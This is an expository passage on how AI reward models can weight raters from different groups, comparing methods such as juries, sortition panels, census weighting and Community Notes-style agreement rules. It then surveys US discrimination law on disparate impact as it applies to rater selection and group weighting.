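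## Proposals for setting the weights openly

Designers who want to give a minority a say at least proportional to its size need a rule for setting the weights. Researchers have proposed several rules, partly because they want different things from an AI system.

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three aims of pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems for people whose values differ. A system has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the ideas the public finds acceptable. A system has steerable pluralism if it faithfully reflects a particular perspective on request, and distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

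In the earlier example of the grieving user, 73 raters were secular and 27 were religious. An Overton system would offer both kinds of comfort in one reply. A steerable system would write the religious reply for a user who wanted it. A distributional system would write the secular reply to 73 per cent of users, regardless of who they were.

Each aim requires designers to make a different decision about weights. Overton pluralism needs a threshold of support or evidence above which an answer counts as reasonable. If the threshold is too low, the system may present a fringe view as one side of a balanced debate. Under steerable pluralism, designers decide which perspectives to allow, and the user chooses among them. Under distributional pluralism, they choose the population, and each view's share of that population becomes its weight. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such a system would also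 repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. They see distributional pluralism as crucial mainly for modelling a population's views, for example when piloting a survey. It is a less obvious aim for a chatbot, since replies drawn at random from the population's views suit fewer users than the majority's reply.

### Choosing a jury

An early proposal was to let whoever deploys a system choose its jury of raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this for detecting toxic comments, using the 17,280 raters in Kumar and colleagues' data. A moderator might ask for six men and six women, divided evenly between four racial groups. The program picks real raters who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions, or takes a majority vote if the decision is yes-or-no. It then repeats this with many other juries of the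 same make-up and reports the median result.

The prediction model learns a vector for each rater as well as for each group, so it can predict different ratings for two Black women on the same jury. Its predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on pooled ratings.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. Using them changed 14 per cent of the classifications, which is a sizeable effect but doesn't show that the new classifications were better. This method can give any group more weight, but only if the dataset records the relevant attribute for every rater.

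How a jury combines its members' views can matter as much as who sits on it. Suppose a jury of twelve judges the output in the 70/30 example, which the first group values at +1 and the second, smaller group at −5. If the jurors decide by majority vote, the second group needs seven seats to reject the output. If the program averages their scores, three seats are enough, because the total is 9 × 1 − 3 × 5 = −6. Publishing the seat numbers therefore doesn't fully disclose the rule unless the developer also publishes how the jurors' views are combined.

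### Matching a population

Citizens' assemblies draw their members by lot, within quotas that match the population, so that the choice isn't left to an organiser. Sana, Wu and Wells (February 2026) applied this method to PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set quotas for US adults by ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters.

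Many panels can meet the same quotas. The lottery maximizes the lowest chance of selection among raters, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters from groups that are scarce in the dataset gain weight because they are needed more often to fill the quotas.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. They trained one model only on a single panel's ratings. For another they kept every rater, but weighted each one by the chance of selection:

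loss = (1/k) × Σ π_i L_i

Here k is the size of the panel, π_i is rater i's chance of selection, and L_i is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. The chances add up to k. Because L_i is an average, people who rated more often don't count for more. This weighted loss equals the loss of a single panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw.

Sana and colleagues tested the models using 75 principles for AI that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions about the principles and ranked the models' answers.

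| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 1 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 3 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 4 |

The panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8 per cent of comparisons, but the weighted model beat it in only 52.0 per cent. This is odd if the panel model won because its raters were representative, since the weights were meant to make the data representative too, and the weighted model had ten times as much of it. The models also ranked in order of dataset size, with the smallest first. All had the same number of training steps, so the panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the unweighted model only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the models on the two smaller datasets for fewer steps and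 got the same order, which counts against repetition as the explanation. But they drew only one panel for their main test, and none of the models in it used 145 raters chosen without quotas. The 52.0 per cent figure is probably a better guide to what representative weights achieve.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Sana and colleagues applied US targets to raters from many countries, so a British Catholic could fill an American Catholic's place. Only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom.

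If the population in the example really is 70/30, even a panel that matches it exactly leaves part of the problem, because the output still gets 51.4 per cent of the votes and a pooled reward model still favours it. The quotas allowed each group's share to miss its target by up to a tenth of that target, so the second group could hold anything from 27 to 33 per cent of the seats. The output's share of the vote would then range from 53.5 to 49.2 per cent, which means the tolerance can decide whether the output wins when the vote is this close.

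Another approach is to estimate each group's preferences and then combine them using census shares. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this for HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 chatbots by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Petrova and colleagues work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Their statistical model gives each chatbot an overall score, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and political affiliation:

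population score = overall score + (1/√3) × Σ (census share × group adjustment)

The sum covers every group on all three dimensions. Suppose a chatbot's adjustment is +0.6 among people under 35, zero among those aged 35 to 54 and −0.6 among people over 54. If these groups make up 28, 33 and 39 per cent of adults, age changes the population score by (0.28 − 0.39) × 0.6 / √3, or about −0.04.

A chatbot that young and old people rate very differently can thus get nearly the same score as one that everybody finds average. In the data, a chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

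HUMAINE ranks finished chatbots rather than training them, but designers could adjust a reward model's scores in the same way. In the 70/30 example, they would estimate the two groups' scores separately, as +1 and −5, and weight them by census shares. The result would be −0.8, so the output would lose. This works only if the adjustments cover the groups that disagree. For example, a division between religious and secular people would show up only to the extent that it correlates with HUMAINE's three dimensions.

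### Proportional influence without group labels

Juries, panels and census weights all need demographic data. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each group influence in proportion to its size without knowing who belongs to it. They define a group as everyone who likes the same reply best.

These people vote for their favourite in every comparison, so they can't be more numerous than its smallest share of the vote against any other reply. Let u_i be that smallest share for reply i. The AI system should then write the reply with probability

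u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_M)

where M is the number of replies. Suppose 50 per cent of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another 30 per cent rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 20 per cent rank them C, B, A. A's worst result is 50 per cent, against B. B's is also 50 per cent, against A, and C's is 20 per cent. The system therefore writes A and B 42 per cent of the time each, and C 17 per cent. B gets more than its supporters' 30 per cent because those who like C best prefer B to A. The method can't tell this second-choice support from first-choice support, but it does guarantee each favourite at least 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of its proportional share.

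With only two replies, the u values add up to 1, and Kim and colleagues prove that the result is exactly proportional, assuming each rater always votes the same way. In the 70/30 example, raters in the first group choose the output only 73 per cent of the time, so the system would write it 51.4 per cent of the time instead of 70, which happens to help the second group.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It recommended every film at least 49 per cent as often as strict proportionality would require. Standard RLHF always recommended the same film, so most groups got no share of the recommendations. The method's recommendations were less popular, however, beating a randomly chosen film in 60 per cent of people's comparisons, compared with 78 per cent under RLHF. A setting in the method adjusts the balance between proportionality and popularity. Kim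 and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every group a share and also always choose a reply that beats all others by majority vote.

The gain was less consistent for language models. When simulated raters differed over the level of expertise they wanted, the worst-served group got 14 per cent of its proportional share, compared with 13 per cent under ordinary preference training. When they differed over style, the worst-served group got 50 per cent, compared with 38 per cent.

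*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with a small set of weighted functions, again without rater identities. For any two replies, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher should equal the share of raters who prefer it. In the grief example, two functions would match the votes: one with a weight of 0.73 that scores the secular reply higher, and one with a weight of 0.27 that scores the religious reply higher.

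Finding a set of functions that perfectly matches the vote shares over many pairs is computationally hard, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. They train the first function on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the votes on new prompts better than any single function that picks a winner could.

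This standard is easy to meet. A function that always picks the secular reply is off by 27 percentage points, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1 between the replies predicts the 73 per cent correctly. The set of functions is more useful than a single model because each function can train a separate AI system. A developer can then show users every system's reply, let them pick a system, or choose one at random according to the weights. These three options correspond to the three aims of pluralistic alignment.

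Halpern and colleagues also prove that designers can remove extreme functions with little loss of accuracy. They define an outlier by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, compared with the best possible function. Suppose 5 per cent of raters disagree with the other 95 per cent about everything. The majority's function disagrees with a random rater 5 per cent of the time and the minority's 95 per cent of the time, or 19 times as often. A cut-off of ten times would remove the minority's function and barely reduce the set's accuracy. Designers who remove outliers are therefore still deciding how large a group must be for its feedback to count.

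### Protecting the group that does worst

A proportional rule still lets a large group get most of what it wants at a small group's expense. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an egalitarian alternative that trains the AI system to raise the score of whichever group currently has the lowest. To infer the groups from rating histories, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

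Their experiments, in which GPT-4 simulated the raters, show why a small group might need protection. When two groups were equally large, an ordinary reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

In one test, replies produced with the worst-off rule beat the original model's 60.0 per cent of the time by the second group's standards, compared with 45.1 per cent for ordinary training on the ten-to-one mix. But the raters used for the worst-off rule seem to have been evenly split, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on an even mix, where the figure was 52.0 per cent. For the first group, the corresponding figures were 57.5 and 56.0 per cent, so the rule helped the second group without hurting the first.

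The rule also depends on where each group's scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 points to all of one group's scores would not change the gaps between those scores or any prediction, but it could change which group has the lowest score. Designers therefore need a common zero point, such as the value of a plain reply, as well as a common unit.

In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoided comparing groups with each other. They compare what each group gets with the best that the same group could get from one fixed mix of replies:

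distortion = value of the group's best fixed mix / value of what the group gets

A distortion of 1.25 means the group gets 80 per cent of what it could have had. The method is designed to keep distortion low for every group at once, which is possible because it can give different users different replies.

Designers list the groups beforehand, and the groups may overlap. The method keeps a mix of replies for each group and draws a user's replies from a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups. It requires the group memberships of both users and raters.

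Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, plus one group that included everyone.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee ratings | Worst-group distortion, AI-generated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One mix for everybody, learned from comparisons | 1.28 | 1.36 |
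| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee data, a single mix learned from everyone's votes left the worst-served group further from its best result than giving each option an equal chance. The groupwise method did better than both, but only slightly better than the equal mix. Brodkey and colleagues had looked at a portion of the ratings and chosen the groups partly because their tastes differed, which favoured the groupwise method. The second dataset contains an AI model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", so there is still no evidence from real chatbot users.

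The theoretical guarantee is also modest when a group's members disagree. If people choose a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time, each group is guaranteed only about 40 per cent of its best achievable value, the same worst case that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. The guaranteed share falls towards zero as choices become fully consistent, because consistent choices don't show how strongly people feel. The guarantee is much stronger if most members of a group like the same reply.

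### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best-known deployed system with a rule of this kind. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the result.

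The core of the published algorithm predicts each rating from four numbers:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm learns raters' viewpoints only from their rating histories, much as a personalised reward model learns a vector for each rater. If people on one side like a note and those on the other dislike it, the last term accounts for the pattern and the note's helpfulness stays low. Penalties in the training formula favour attributing the ratings to that term over giving the note a high helpfulness. In the core version, a note has typically needed a helpfulness of at least 0.40 for X to show it. X has changed the details several times and has added versions for particular regions and topics.

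Suppose raters' viewpoints are either +1 or −1, and everyone at +1 rates a note 1 while everyone at −1 rates it 0. Ignoring the penalties and raters' generosity, the best fit splits the ratings into a shared part of 0.5 and a viewpoint part of 0.5, whether the +1 side supplies 50 or 95 per cent of the ratings. Each side therefore gets roughly equal weight whatever its size, which benefits the smaller side most.

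In the 70/30 example, the output gets 73.1 per cent of the first group's votes and 0.7 per cent of the second group's. The shared part is the midpoint of these two figures, about 37 per cent, so the output loses.

This protection covers only the main line of disagreement. In American data, the viewpoint the algorithm learns tends to follow the left-right divide, so a small ethnic or religious group with members on both sides gets no special weight. If a reward model's designers used the same method but excluded political affiliation, the method would probably reintroduce it as a viewpoint and base the weights on it.

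The rule also keeps most proposed notes from appearing. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to write something. Designers who borrowed the rule would need a default reply for cases where no reply wins support on both sides.

### How the rules judge the same output

The verdict on the output in the 70/30 example depends mostly on the rule.

| Rule | Information about raters | Result |
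|---|---|---|
| Headcount vote, counting each rater's lasting preference | Which ratings came from the same person | The output wins by 70 to 30 |
| Pooled training on a representative panel | Demographics | The output wins with 51.4 per cent |
| Influence in proportion to votes | None | The system writes it 51.4 per cent of the time |
| Headcount average of group scores | Each rater's group | The output loses, with −0.8 |
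| Worst-off group | Each rater's group, recorded or inferred | The output loses, with −5 against 0 |
| Agreement across viewpoints | Which ratings came from the same person | The output loses, with 37 per cent |
| Separate replies for each group | The group of each rater and user | Only the first group sees it |

The headcount average and the worst-off rule agree here because the second group's objection is so strong. If that group valued the output at −0.5, the headcount average would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.55 and the output would win. It would still lose under the worst-off rule, even if the second group made up only 1 per cent of raters, because the rule gives all the weight to whichever group does worst. Giving one group all the weight is hard to defend when its objection is a matter of taste, but much easier when the objection concerns a slur or someone's access to college.

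Separate replies can spare users content they dislike, but they don't protect other people who receive those replies. If a user asks for a birthday message for a friend, the system tailors it to the user, so the friend may receive a message with a slur in it. The law may also restrict replies that depend on race or sex.

### Who draws the groups

When a rule assigns weights to groups, whoever defines the groups has power over the result. If each group has equal weight, splitting the majority into more groups can reverse a result, as the slur example showed. Gordon and colleagues leave the decision to the practitioner and suggest that communities could help choose their juries. Quotas based on a census are harder to manipulate, but someone still has to decide which attributes have quotas. Sana and colleagues used seven attributes, which did not include political affiliation.

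Halpern and colleagues doubt that weights should be based on fixed groups. They argue that preferences change with context, and that people with identical recorded traits can still disagree sharply. Demographics predict ratings only weakly on most tasks, which supports this argument. But without groups, nobody can check who benefits. The same votes can come from many different mixtures of people, so a function with a weight of 0.27 need not represent any actual 27 per cent of raters. A religious organisation could examine a published quota for its members, but it could not find them in a set of anonymous reward functions.

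Brodkey and colleagues instead propose listing many groups rather than arguing about a few. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so designers can add women, Black people and Black women as three overlapping groups. This makes it harder to leave a group out unnoticed, although each group still needs enough raters.

Overlapping attributes cause more trouble for other rules. Sana and colleagues set a separate quota for each attribute, so a panel could meet its quotas for women and for Black members with hardly any Black women. Petrova and colleagues add up separate adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics, so their model would miss a preference that only young Republicans share. If someone has two labels on the same dimension, the model averages the adjustments for those labels.

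A weighting scheme needs a default for people with no recorded group. Petrova and colleagues set the missing adjustment to zero, which treats the person as average on that dimension. Sana and colleagues put no quota on people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", so their share of the panel can drift. Brodkey and colleagues include a group that contains everyone, so a person in no other group gets replies from the mix for the whole population. These defaults are sensible, but they all tend to pull people who protect their privacy towards the majority.

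### Small groups and strategic raters

Giving a small group extra weight also increases chance error. In the slur example, 8 of the 10 minority raters and 36 of the other 90 preferred the reply without the slur. If everyone counts equally, the standard error of the combined result is about 4.8 percentage points. If each group counts for half, it rises to 6.8 points, because ten people determine half of the result.

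The best remedy is to recruit more people from small groups and set the weights separately. Increasing the number of minority raters from 10 to 50, with each group still counting for half, reduces the standard error to 3.8 points. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues took this approach, collecting between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each of 22 demographic groups and then weighting the groups by their census shares.

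When more raters aren't available, the three approaches handle small groups differently, but none reliably represents a very small one. Gordon and colleagues' interface doesn't allow a group on the jury if it has too few jurors to draw from. Petrova and colleagues' model pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero, which makes them more stable but weakens real disagreement. In Brodkey and colleagues' method, getting the same statistical guarantee for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population takes ten times as many comparisons overall as for one that makes up 10 per cent.

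Raters might also misreport their preferences to gain influence. A worst-off rule invites this, because a group that exaggerates its dissatisfaction can direct the whole of the training. Proportional influence limits the reward for lying. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the raters can't raise its favourite reply i above a probability of

u_i / (u_i + 1 − w)

In the earlier example, 30 per cent of raters like B best and u for B is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5 / 1.2, or 42 per cent. B already gets that much when everyone is honest, so its supporters gain nothing by lying. In the film test, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite by 6.1 percentage points on average under standard RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under a nearly proportional version of the new method.

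Manipulating Community Notes takes more patience. A campaign whose members all rate in one direction looks like a single viewpoint, so it can't supply the agreement between differing viewpoints that a note needs. Its members would first have to build up rating histories that place some of them on the other side. An organised group could do this, and could use the public code to work out how the algorithm will process those histories.

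Rules that rely on demographics have a simpler weakness, because people usually report their own demographics. A paid rater who learns that a panel is short of members of some religion can claim to belong to it. A recruitment company can compare the claim with the person's earlier survey answers, but it can't verify a belief. Under the groupwise method, a user who gives a false answer changes only the replies they receive, while a rater who does so changes the replies for everyone in the group, especially in the small groups that the extra weight is supposed to help.

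## What discrimination law says about rater traits and group weights

Quotas, weighted panels and separate replies for each group all treat people differently by group. US law often forbids this as disparate treatment when the groups are defined by race or sex. In some areas the law also forbids disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice, such as conditioning on a survey answer, burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is the closest legal counterpart to the complaint about proxies.

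Neither doctrine gives anyone a right to equal influence over a reward model. The relevant statutes cover jobs, housing, credit, contracts and federally funded programmes. They apply directly to rater attributes only when those attributes affect one of these areas, and are otherwise only an analogy.

### The disparate impact test

The disparate impact doctrine began in 1971 with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Duke Power had openly kept Black employees at a North Carolina plant in its lowest-paid department. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made that illegal, the company used a high school diploma and two general aptitude tests to decide who could get the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its Black men. Employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs well. The Court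 ruled unanimously for the Black employees because the company had not shown that its requirements measured the ability to do the work.

Congress wrote a version of the test into employment law in 1991. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed, by five votes to four, that the doctrine also applies to housing. A Dallas organisation had argued that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court allowed such claims but required proof that a particular policy caused the disparity, partly because defendants might adopt racial quotas if statistical disparities alone could make them liable.

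In outline, the test has four steps:

1. The claimant identifies a specific practice.
2. The claimant shows that the practice causes a disparity between groups.
3. The defendant justifies the practice, which for an employer means showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
4. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

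### The test applied to survey traits

Suppose an employer shortlists job applicants with an AI system that learned from a reward model conditioned on raters' survey answers. The system shortlists 30 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants, so the second rate is two thirds of the first. A 1978 federal guideline treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

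Identifying the practice may be difficult, because the gap could come from the survey question, the attribute value the developer chose for deployment, or the underlying language model. When the Texas case, *Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs*, returned to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the court applied what it called a more onerous burden of proof. The organisation lost because it had challenged the state's general use of discretion and had not isolated a specific policy. Employment law is more lenient towards claimants. Under the 1991 statute, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. That could suit a neural network, although a developer who can retrain the reward model without the survey answers has shown that at least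 this element is separable.

Retraining without the survey answers also helps show how much of the ten-point gap conditioning caused. If the retrained system shortlists 30 and 21 per cent of the two groups, conditioning caused only one point, and the applicant has a weak case against conditioning but a much stronger one against the system as a whole. If it shortlists 30 and 28 per cent, conditioning caused eight points.

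These percentages describe applicants, whereas the evidence on proxies mostly describes raters. A survey answer could predict raters' race perfectly without affecting which applicants the system favours, and an answer that isn't a proxy for race could still disadvantage Black applicants. In the earlier example of online abuse, the groups' average predictions differed by 12.5 points, 10 of which came from the experience of abuse. If those predictions decided who got a job, the full 12.5 points would count as a disparity that the employer would have to justify.

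The employer in this example would probably struggle most with the justification. Conditioning makes the reward model better at predicting what raters like, but raters may like a cover letter for reasons that have nothing to do with the job. The Supreme Court rejected Duke Power's aptitude tests for much the same reason.

If the employer justifies the system, the applicant can propose a version without the survey answers, or one that includes race in training and averages it out. Eldagla and colleagues' results on Community Alignment suggest that dropping rater information may reduce accuracy only slightly. Averaging race out is riskier because it uses race.

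### Who could bring a claim

The most realistic claim a rater could bring is about hiring. Suppose a company hires raters as employees and tests how often applicants agree with its researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Suppose also that 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants pass, because the questions include contested judgements about slurs. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.75, and the test is a specific practice that clearly causes the disparity.

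Whether the company could justify this test may depend on which of Coyne's roles it gives its raters. Agreement with the designers is arguably job-related if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement. Requiring that agreement is hard to defend if the company hires raters to report what their communities think. An obvious alternative would be to test raters only on questions with clear answers.

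The table lists people who might complain and the US law that comes closest to covering them.

| Complaint | Closest law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant for a job as an employed rater fails an agreement test | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Settled that effects in hiring count; conjecture how a court would judge this test |
| A freelance rater fails the same test | Section 1981, on contracts | Settled that only intentional race discrimination counts |
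| An employed rater's judgements get little weight | Title VII | Conjecture, and weak unless pay or work suffers |
| A group's views count for little, and the person complaining never rated or used the system | None | No statute fits |
| A user gets replies that suit other groups better | Public accommodation laws | Conjecture |
| An employer or landlord rejects someone with the system's help | Title VII or the Fair Housing Act | Settled that effects count; causation is hard to prove |
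| A lender rejects someone with the system's help | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In dispute |
| A student or patient gets worse service in a federally funded programme | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Settled that private claimants must prove intent |

Developers often buy ratings through contractors, and whether a rater is an employee or a freelancer affects which discrimination laws apply. Title VII protects employees and applicants for employment, and courts decide who is an employee mainly by how much control the company has over the work. A freelancer can sue under section 1981, an 1866 law that gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts. Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, and in 1982 the Supreme Court limited it to intentional discrimination.

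Raters have a weaker complaint about the low weight given to their judgements. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a discriminatory transfer must show some harm, but not significant harm. The harm must still concern a term or condition of employment, and a rater whose pay and hours are unchanged has not obviously suffered such harm when a loss function gives their votes less weight.

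Ordinary chatbot users are in a similar position. The federal law on public accommodations lists places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In 2003 a federal court in Virginia decided that it did not cover AOL's chat rooms. Some state laws are broader, but a user would still have to show that less suitable replies amount to unequal service.

Discrimination law applies when an AI system influences a decision about a job or a home, and companies other than the one that made the decision may also face claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed disparate impact claims to proceed against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. A court would have to extend that theory to apply it to a company that trained a general-purpose reward model.

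### What federal agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of ending disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change which cases the government brings and which regulations agencies keep, and the agencies have since acted on both.

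Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The deleted text had barred recipients from using methods with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The department argued that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and that liability for effects pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race.

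The rule changed little for private claimants, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations. Only the government could enforce them, and the Justice Department describes its own enforcement since then as minimal and sporadic. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, it had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews, and it doesn't know how many of these concerned disparate impact alone. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims.

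Other departments made matching changes in 2026: Commerce in April (Federal Register, 2026), Transportation in June (Department of Transportation, 2026), Labor in early July (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026), and Education on July 24 (Department of Education, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services announced its rule on July 23 and, like the Justice Department, issued it without asking for public comment. A hospital or university therefore faces much less risk from federal officials if its chatbot unintentionally serves one racial group worse.

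HHS will still weigh statistical disparities along with other evidence when it looks for intentional discrimination. The Department of Justice also kept a regulation under which funding recipients should have racial and ethnic data on the people their programmes benefit. This gives some official support to a funded organisation that collects such data to audit an AI system.

The change for lenders goes further. The regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July 21, 2026, replaces that wording with a statement that the Act does not provide for this test.

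The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statutes. Employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. Both phrases refer to consequences. The credit statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB argues that this phrase does not refer to consequences.

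Critics have two good replies. The first is that in 2015 the Supreme Court also recognised effects claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans, even though that section contains no such phrase. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this point, and that an earlier case had relied on effects language elsewhere in the same provision, language that the credit statute lacks. The second is that when Congress expanded the credit statute in 1976, a Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority.

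In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations asked a federal court in Washington to set the rule aside (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). One of the plaintiffs, SolasAI, makes software that tests algorithms for bias. According to the Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

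In January 2026, the housing department proposed a more limited change, which would delete its regulation on discriminatory effects and leave the subject to the courts (HUD, 2026). The regulation set out who has to prove what, and HUD argues that it no longer reflects current case law. But the 2015 decision interprets the Fair Housing Act itself, so deleting the regulation would not end discriminatory-effects claims. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) warns that the deletion could make them more complex and harder to enforce.

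### Where claims about effects survive

Disparate impact claims are most secure in employment, because Congress wrote the test into Title VII and only Congress can remove it. The Supreme Court has also recognised such claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly covers some employment standards that have a discriminatory effect. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* says the 2025 order pushed federal agencies to drop pending cases and seek to end court orders they had already won. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits, but they have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves.

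Mortgage applicants will still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act even if the CFPB wins its case. At the federal level, applicants for credit cards or car loans can rely only on the credit statute. They can still ask a court to read it differently from the CFPB, because the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations in 2024. A lender could respond that it followed the regulation in good faith, which is a defence under the statute.

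State law may matter more now. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment law also allows claims based on discriminatory effects. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

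The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the 2025 order told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides these state laws. The order can't override them by itself, so they stay in force unless Congress or a court displaces them.

Like the federal statutes, the state laws mostly concern decisions about people. An Illinois resident whose religious views barely influence a chatbot's replies has no better claim under Illinois law than under federal law.

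### When hiring or weighting by group is the violation

A developer who sees that a minority has too little influence might recruit more raters from that group, give their ratings more weight, or lower the passing score on an agreement test. If the group is defined by race, each of these steps uses race deliberately.

Setting a lower passing score for some groups is the clearest case. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to a government practice of reporting job seekers' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group. An employer that passes white applicants at 75 per cent agreement and Black applicants at 65 per cent would break this rule. Subtracting each group's average, one of the remedies for proxies, would also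 break it if an employer applied it to test scores. The ban covers only the selection or referral of candidates for employment or promotion, so it doesn't stop a developer from reweighting ratings that people have already supplied.

Discarding a test's results can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that employers may consider how to make a test fair for everyone before they give it. A company therefore takes less legal risk if it removes contested questions from its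 agreement test before anyone takes it than if it cancels the results afterwards.

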